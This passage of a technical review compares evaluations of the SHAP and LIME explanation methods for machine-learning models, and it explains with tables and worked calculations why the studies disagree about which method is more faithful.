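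Some results do hold when the test changes. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) compares the methods on six models that predict how goods travel. Deleting SHAP's top five features changed the predicted probabilities by 18.3 percentage points on average, compared with 16.3 for LIME's top five and 4.7 for five random features. In a second version of the test, repeated 20 times, the changes were 19.3, 17.9 and 5.9 points. Both methods find features that matter to these models. SHAP led LIME by 2.0 points in the first version and 1.4 in the second, while the effect of deleting SHAP's features ranged from 14.0 to 24.4 points across models.

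## Why the studies disagree about which method wins

SHAP has won more of these experiments than LIME, but LIME has won some by a wide margin and several ended close to a draw. Here are the main ones, with one result from each:

| Year | Study | Data | Models | What counts as correct | Conversion rule | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Ignatiev | Five datasets | Boosted trees | The features guarantee the prediction and none can go | LIME: the size of a minimal explanation. SHAP: not stated | Level, at about 23% correct |
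| 2021 | Yalcin and colleagues | Generated strings | Random forests | The top symbols belong to the planted explanation | Top k | SHAP, by 26% or more |
| 2021 | Amparore and colleagues | Four datasets | Six kinds of classifier | Five metrics, including agreement with the model near the input | Top K | Depends on the metric (LIME led by 0.76 to 0.38 on local fidelity in one case) |
| 2022 | Yu and colleagues | 24 datasets | Decision lists, boosted trees, neural networks | The features guarantee the prediction or answer "why not" | Every score that supports the prediction | SHAP, by 73% to 38% on boosted trees |
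| 2022 | Agarwal and colleagues | Adult, HELOC | Logistic regression | The top features match the largest coefficients | Top features | LIME, by 0.91 to 0.20 on HELOC |
| 2022 | Naretto and colleagues | Three datasets | Logistic regression, boosted trees | Agreement with the model, or the effect of removing features | A simple model, or a ranking | LIME on the first measure, SHAP on the second for eight of nine models |
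| 2023 | Yu and colleagues | 11 tabular datasets, images | Boosted trees | The scores match how often features appear in minimal explanations | Scores without their signs | Level on tables (tau of 0.00 and 0.02), SHAP on images |
| 2023 | Carmichael and Scheirer | Four datasets, 2,000 formulas | Additive models | The scores match the true contributions | Scores added up in groups | SHAP, usually by a factor of more than 50 |
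| 2025 | Corrales and colleagues | Two medical datasets | Neural network, random forest | The scores predict changes in the output | None | LIME, by 0.08 to 0.23 on thyroid cancer (lower is better) |
| 2025 | Jemaa and colleagues | Network traffic | Boosted trees | The ranking matches one minimal explanation | A ranking | Nearly level (tau of 0.15 for LIME and 0.11 for SHAP) |
| 2026 | Pereira and colleagues | 32 datasets | Several | The scores track the effect of perturbing features | None | SHAP, by 0.42 to 0.14 on one of two metrics |

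Much of the disagreement arises because the studies define "correct" differently. LIME does well when a test measures fit near the input or compares the scores with coefficients, and SHAP does well when a test compares the scores with contributions measured from an average, because each method computes what those tests measure.

Ignatiev found that SHAP and LIME performed equally, while Yu and colleagues found that SHAP performed much better. The checking method can't explain this disagreement, because both studies used a logic solver to check whether the features in an explanation guarantee a boosted-tree model's prediction.

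### How many features the experimenters kept

Ignatiev counts an explanation as correct only if it is minimal, whereas Yu and colleagues also accept redundant ones. Adding Ignatiev's redundant and correct shares together puts the two studies on the same broad definition:

| Valid explanations of boosted trees | LIME | SHAP | Anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| adult, 2020 | 38.7% | 29.3% | 19.5% |
| lending, 2020 | 76.0% | 83.0% | 97.0% |
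| recidivism, 2020 | 5.9% | 14.1% | 0.6% |
| compas, 2020 | 28.1% | 39.6% | 15.6% |
| german, 2020 | 14.7% | 37.0% | 0.3% |
| **Average of the five, 2020** | **32.7%** | **40.6%** | **26.6%** |
| **Average in the 2022 study** | **38.3%** | **72.9%** | **13.9%** |

The definition explains some of the disagreement, since SHAP now leads in 2020 as well. But its lead is 8 points in 2020 and 35 points in 2022, so something else must also differ.

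One likely cause is that the studies used different conversion rules. Ignatiev and colleagues limited LIME to the number of features in a minimal explanation, while Yu and colleagues kept every supporting feature.

A simple calculation shows how much length can matter. Suppose a prediction depends on n features and has one minimal explanation, which contains m of them. If a method picks k features at random, the chance that its set is valid is

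$$P(\text{valid})=\frac{\binom{n-m}{k-m}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The recidivism dataset has 15 features, and its minimal explanations average six:

| Features picked at random | Chance of a valid set | Are the valid sets redundant? |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.02% | Never |
| 8 | 0.6% | Always |
| 10 | 4.2% | Always |
| 12 | 18.5% | Always |
| 15 | 100% | Always |

A method that uses no information about the model can therefore raise its share of valid explanations from almost zero to nearly one in five by listing 12 features instead of six. SHAP's rise from 41% to 73% could also be partly due to the longer list.

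Length probably isn't the whole reason, though, because the looser rule also applied to LIME, and LIME's average rose by only 6 points. Yu and colleagues note that both methods give weights to all the features, so LIME could have returned equally long lists. Either LIME gave fewer features a supporting score, or it more often gave the wrong sign to a feature that the guarantee needed. The average length of all the explanations, including the incorrect ones, would help distinguish these possibilities.

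Anchor provides a rough check on whether the 2022 datasets were just easier, because it returns a rule and neither study had to convert its output. Its average fell from 27% in 2020 to 14% in 2022. This is only weak evidence against easier datasets, because the 2020 average would have been 9% without the lending dataset.

Several other differences still prevent a direct comparison:

- The 2022 study also accepted answers to "why not" questions.
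- Its models had 25 trees per class instead of 50, and it divided numeric features into intervals.
- Its average covers 62 versions of 24 datasets, so a dataset with three versions counts three times.
- It lists 65 features for adult, compared with 12 in the 2019 paper, presumably because each category or interval became a separate yes/no column. If SHAP and LIME scored those columns separately, even the lengths of their explanations aren't comparable.

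Adult, compas, lending and recidivism appear in both studies, so comparing results on those four datasets alone would remove one of these differences.

The choice of conversion also matters in tests that use the scores themselves. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) turns each method's scores into a predictor and measures its fit with R², where 1 is perfect. On real datasets and four families of models, SHAP came first and LIME last, 0.258 behind. But LIME's score differed by more than 0.2 between two ways of building the predictor, while SHAP's differed by 0.025. The choice between them can therefore change LIME's result by almost as much as the gap between the methods.

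### How the data affect the scores

In the 2020 study, the share of valid explanations depended more on the dataset than on the method. Excluding the lending dataset lowers the average share from 33% to 22% for LIME and from 41% to 30% for SHAP, but the gap between the two methods stays at about 8 percentage points.

In *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data*, Ayad, Bonnier and colleagues (2025) varied the data to see how this affects explanations of tree-based models. They generated 24 datasets with two features, X₁ and X₂. In some, the class was the exclusive-or of the two features, so it was 1 when exactly one of them was on. In the others, the class was the opposite of X₁, and the formula didn't use X₂. They set the correlation between the features to 0, 0.1, 0.9 or 1 and flipped 0%, 25% or 50% of the class labels as noise.

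None of the methods matched the right answers on average. LIME's scores were among the least affected by noise and correlation, but LIME scored X₂ too highly when it was unimportant. SHAP scored X₁ higher than X₂ in the exclusive-or datasets, where both features should have counted equally. Its scores also varied more than LIME's when only X₁ mattered. Ayad and colleagues report that SHAP's explanations were the least consistent with the right answers. Even so, they recommend avoiding LIME for data with irrelevant features, and suggest TreeSHAP or a sampling version of SHAP for speed.

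The importances that explanations are scored against are questionable. When the class depends only on X₁, Ayad and colleagues assign X₁ an importance of 1 and X₂ an importance equal to the correlation between them. With a correlation of 0.9, rescaling these to add up to 1 gives 0.53 and 0.47. But the decision tree they trained on the noise-free version of this dataset used only X₁, according to the tree's importance scores. An explanation that gave X₁ all the credit would describe the tree correctly but score poorly, while LIME's tendency to credit X₂ would bring it closer to the assigned importances.

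The equal shares for the exclusive-or are doubtful too. Suppose that a is on in half the records, b is on in 80% of them, and the two are independent. When both are on, the output is 0, compared with an average of 0.5. The Shapley values come from these changes:

| Order of arrival | Change from a | Change from b |
|---|---|---|
| a, b | −0.3 | −0.2 |
| b, a | −0.5 | 0 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **−0.4** | **−0.1** |

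The formula depends equally on a and b, but a gets four times as much credit because b is usually on. An imbalance like this could make SHAP favour one feature even when its calculation is correct.

In the noisiest third of the 24 datasets, the researchers flipped half the labels at random. This removed any connection between the features and the class, so the models had nothing to learn and their accuracy fell to about 50%. The researchers still assigned importance to the features in these datasets.

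Ayad and colleagues also explained random forests on four real datasets, and whether SHAP or LIME was more stable depended on the dataset. A method is stable if it gives similar explanations for similar inputs. If lower scores are better, SHAP was more stable on adult, heart disease and cervical cancer, and LIME was more stable on german. The paper's text mostly follows this interpretation, but one caption gives the opposite one. On adult, the other methods shared at least 90% of their top ten features, but this agreement means little because this version of adult had only 11 features, so any two top tens must share at least nine.

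### Agreement with the data instead of the model

In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024) tested whether explanations recover the relationships in the data. They generated 81 datasets of 5,000 records each from formulas that combined plain, squared and interacting features. The datasets covered every combination of three levels each for the number of features, the strength of correlation, the number of squared terms and the number of interaction terms. For each dataset, they searched several families of models and explained the best one.

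They first tested direction. If G is the true formula and e_j(x) is the score for feature j, they changed that feature by a small amount δ and checked whether

$$\operatorname{sign}\bigl(e_j(x_{j,\delta})-e_j(x)\bigr)=\operatorname{sign}\bigl(G(x_{j,\delta})-G(x)\bigr)$$

Here x_{j,δ} is the input after the change. The score is the share of changes for which the signs match, with a separate rule for changes that barely affect the outcome. For LIME, the left side is the sign of the slope times δ.

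SHAP recovered direction better than LIME on average, and both usually did well. But LIME's direction score fell to about 0.5 on its worst datasets, which is close to chance. SHAP had more trouble with strength, meaning the order of the features by importance. The correlation between its ranking and the reference ranking fell to about 0.5 in the worst cases.

The strength scores can't show which method is better, because Wang and colleagues scored each method against its own reference. They compared SHAP's ranking for the trained model with SHAP's ranking for the true formula, and did the same with LIME. A method that returned the same ranking whatever it was explaining would score a perfect 1.

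Like the tests with planted answers, these tests measure agreement with the data, not with the model. For each dataset, Wang and colleagues selected ten models whose accuracies were within 3% of one another. On one dataset, SHAP ranked the same feature first for one model and 11th out of 20 for another. Both rankings could describe their models accurately, but they can't both match the formula.

Weaker models also make explanations look worse. A 0.05 increase in a model's accuracy was associated with a 0.104 increase in SHAP's direction score. Of the data's properties, correlation between features hurt explanations the most, probably because it lets models substitute one feature for another. Studies of this kind can disagree about SHAP and LIME just because one study's models learned the data better than another's.

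Wang and colleagues found that when equally accurate models produced similar importance rankings, those rankings were more likely to match the reference. The correlation was 0.79 for SHAP and 0.70 for LIME, so disagreement between the rankings is a useful warning that they may be wrong. Agreement between the models' predictions was almost useless for this purpose, with correlations of 0.09 and 0.02.

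The distinction between model and data matters in practice. Wang and colleagues judged that 42.5% of 181 business-related papers using SHAP or LIME had treated the explanations as evidence about the data. A high score from a solver would not justify that use. Nor would a low score on these 81 datasets show that SHAP or LIME had misdescribed a model.

### The model, the SHAP algorithm and LIME's settings

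The 2022 study gives the best evidence on whether model type matters, because it used the same datasets and conversion rule for all three types. Without background knowledge, LIME's explanations were correct 38% of the time on boosted trees, 6% on decision lists and 8% on neural networks. LIME works the same way on every model, so a change of algorithm can't explain the difference. Boosted trees had the shortest minimal explanations on all four datasets that Yu and colleagues describe in detail, which probably made them easier to explain.

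SHAP also did best on boosted trees, where it probably ran as TreeSHAP. But it improved on its results for the other two models by only 14 to 23 points, while LIME improved by 30 to 32. Most of SHAP's improvement may therefore have come from the models, not from TreeSHAP's exact calculation.

Other evidence suggests that the choice of SHAP algorithm makes little difference on small tabular problems. Ayad and colleagues found that KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP had the same top ten features on the german dataset, seven in the same positions. The algorithms differed more on the cervical cancer dataset, which had 35 features. There, the average distance between an algorithm's scores and those of the other methods was 0.36 for TreeSHAP, 0.87 for the sampling version and 1.44 for KernelSHAP. Sampling error may be the reason, since the number of feature subsets grows quickly with the number of features.

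On images, different versions of SHAP perform very differently. In *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, Klein, Lüth and colleagues ranked 17 explanation methods on 11 measures of faithfulness, which are meant to show whether an explanation follows the model's behaviour. DeepLIFT SHAP and Expected Gradients, two versions of SHAP that use a neural network's internals, had average ranks of 4.8 and 5.9. KernelSHAP averaged 14.3, barely ahead of LIME at 14.7. A study that compares "SHAP" with LIME on images could therefore find a large gap or almost none, depending on the version it uses.

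LIME's settings can change the meaning of its scores. Patel notes that LIME's software by default divides every numeric feature into four ranges and scores whether a value falls in the same range as the input. With this setting off, the score is a slope. For example, if a lender favours high incomes and an applicant's income is low, the slope for income is positive because more income would help. The default score would normally be negative because being in the low range hurts. A rule that keeps only features with positive scores would therefore drop income under the default setting but keep it when the setting is off.

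Keeping every score with a supporting sign therefore makes sense only for scores that describe the feature's current value. Yu and colleagues used the default settings on data they had already divided into intervals, so their rule was probably reasonable for LIME. Applying the same rule to LIME's slopes would be a mistake.

The default also affects fidelity. In Patel's experiment, the median R² of LIME's local model was 0.545 with the ranges off and about 0.62 with them on. A related problem arises when each category, such as an occupation, has its own column. LIME can then create people with two occupations or none, and one real feature receives many scores. Patel avoided this by treating occupation as a single feature.

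### What a single run is worth

LIME and KernelSHAP both rely on random samples, so some differences between studies could be due to chance. Patel measured this variation using one random forest and 120 people from the Adult dataset. The experiment divided ages into 3, 5 or 10 ranges, using two different ways of choosing the ranges, then replaced each exact age with the midpoint of its range and recorded how much the score for age changed. Patel ran KernelSHAP three times and LIME five times under each condition.

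LIME's results were 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent across repeats. To judge whether grouping the ages had a noticeable effect, Patel compared it with the change from rerunning each method on the original data:

| Result | KernelSHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Typical change in age's share of the total attribution from a rerun | 0.09 percentage points | 0.44 percentage points |
| Conditions in which grouping ages changed the raw score by more than a rerun did | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
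| Typical overlap of the top three features between reruns | 100% | 100% |

Four of LIME's six changes were no larger than its ordinary variation, so without the reruns a reader could have mistaken them for real effects. But this variation is small in absolute terms and rarely affects the top three features, so chance should matter less for a rule that keeps only the top few features than for a test that compares full rankings. Because the sampling budgets were unequal, the ratio of 2.5 to 4.6 applies only to Patel's settings.

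Random sampling also probably had little effect on the 2020 study's averages over many explanations. Suppose that 10% of the 5,579 verdicts on LIME's explanations for the adult dataset were decided by an independent coin toss in each run. Hundreds of individual verdicts could change between runs, but the total would typically vary by about 12 explanations, or 0.2 percentage points, so the published figure of 61.3% incorrect would hardly move.

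Small tests give less reliable results. A percentage based on 100 randomly chosen records has a margin of error of up to about 10 points, not counting any variation in the explanation method, so a gap of a few points in a test of that size is no reason to prefer one method.

Training only one model per dataset is a bigger problem for the 2020 percentages, because explaining more records doesn't average out the differences between models. Wang and colleagues' results show that another model with similar accuracy could rank the features quite differently. The percentages therefore describe five particular models fairly precisely, but they are a much less certain guide to boosted trees in general.

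The number of datasets matters for the same reason. SHAP had fewer incorrect explanations on four of the five datasets. If each method were equally likely to win on any dataset, there would still be a 38% chance that one of them would win on at least four. Having thousands of records per dataset can't make up for having only five datasets. The 2022 study is stronger in this respect because it used 24.

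Repeating a run can't show whether an explanation is correct because, as Patel points out, a method that always returned the same scores would be perfectly stable. Which method is more stable depends on what changes. LIME varied more than KernelSHAP when Patel reran them, but grouping the ages moved KernelSHAP's scores 3 to 14 times as much as LIME's, measured as shares of the total attribution. KernelSHAP's larger shift could be a weakness in SHAP or a proper response to the changed input. *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025) found both methods unstable on a neural network, with average robustness scores below its threshold of 0.50, and excluded them from its main analysis.

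### Eighteen studies with conflicting results

The disagreement extends beyond SHAP and LIME. In 2024, Klein and colleagues tabulated 18 earlier studies that evaluated explanation methods for images. The studies covered different methods, and their results for the same method often differed. For example, assessments of GradCAM, which highlights regions of an image using a network's internal signals, were contradictory depending on the set-up.

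Most of these studies used very few measures. Two relied on visual inspection alone, and four used a single metric. Klein and colleagues argue that this creates a risk of selection bias, because a method may win on the chosen metric and lose on others that supposedly measure the same quality.

Their own benchmark used 20 metrics and covered flat images, three-dimensional scans and point clouds, which represent objects as sets of points in space. The results for LIME and KernelSHAP on the 11 faithfulness metrics show how easily a small study could pick either winner:

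| Data | Methods ranked | LIME's average rank | KernelSHAP's average rank | Metrics that favour LIME | Metrics that favour KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 17 | 14.7 | 14.3 | 4 | 7 |
| Three-dimensional scans | 17 | 8.8 | 8.8 | 7 | 4 |
| Point clouds | 14 | 5.2 | 7.0 | 7 | 4 |

A researcher using one randomly chosen metric would find LIME ahead about a third of the time on images and about two-thirds of the time on point clouds. Klein and colleagues also tested whether the faithfulness metrics agreed on a method's rank more closely than random rankings would. On images, the metrics agreed this closely in 78% of dataset-model combinations for KernelSHAP and 56% for LIME, but in only 44% on average across all the methods.

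Using more metrics doesn't settle what "correct" should mean, because several metrics can share the same bias. Klein and colleagues give the example of their complexity measures, which agreed almost perfectly but treated every pixel separately. These measures rated scattered dots as simpler than a single highlighted region, although a person would probably find the region easier to understand.

Some of the disagreement may come from differences in image size. Klein and colleagues ranked KernelSHAP low, which contradicts earlier findings that it was faithful and robust. They note that one of the earlier studies used lower-dimensional images. In their own tests, KernelSHAP and LIME both did better on point clouds, which have fewer dimensions than the images they used. They advise against using either method for high-dimensional data with complex relationships.
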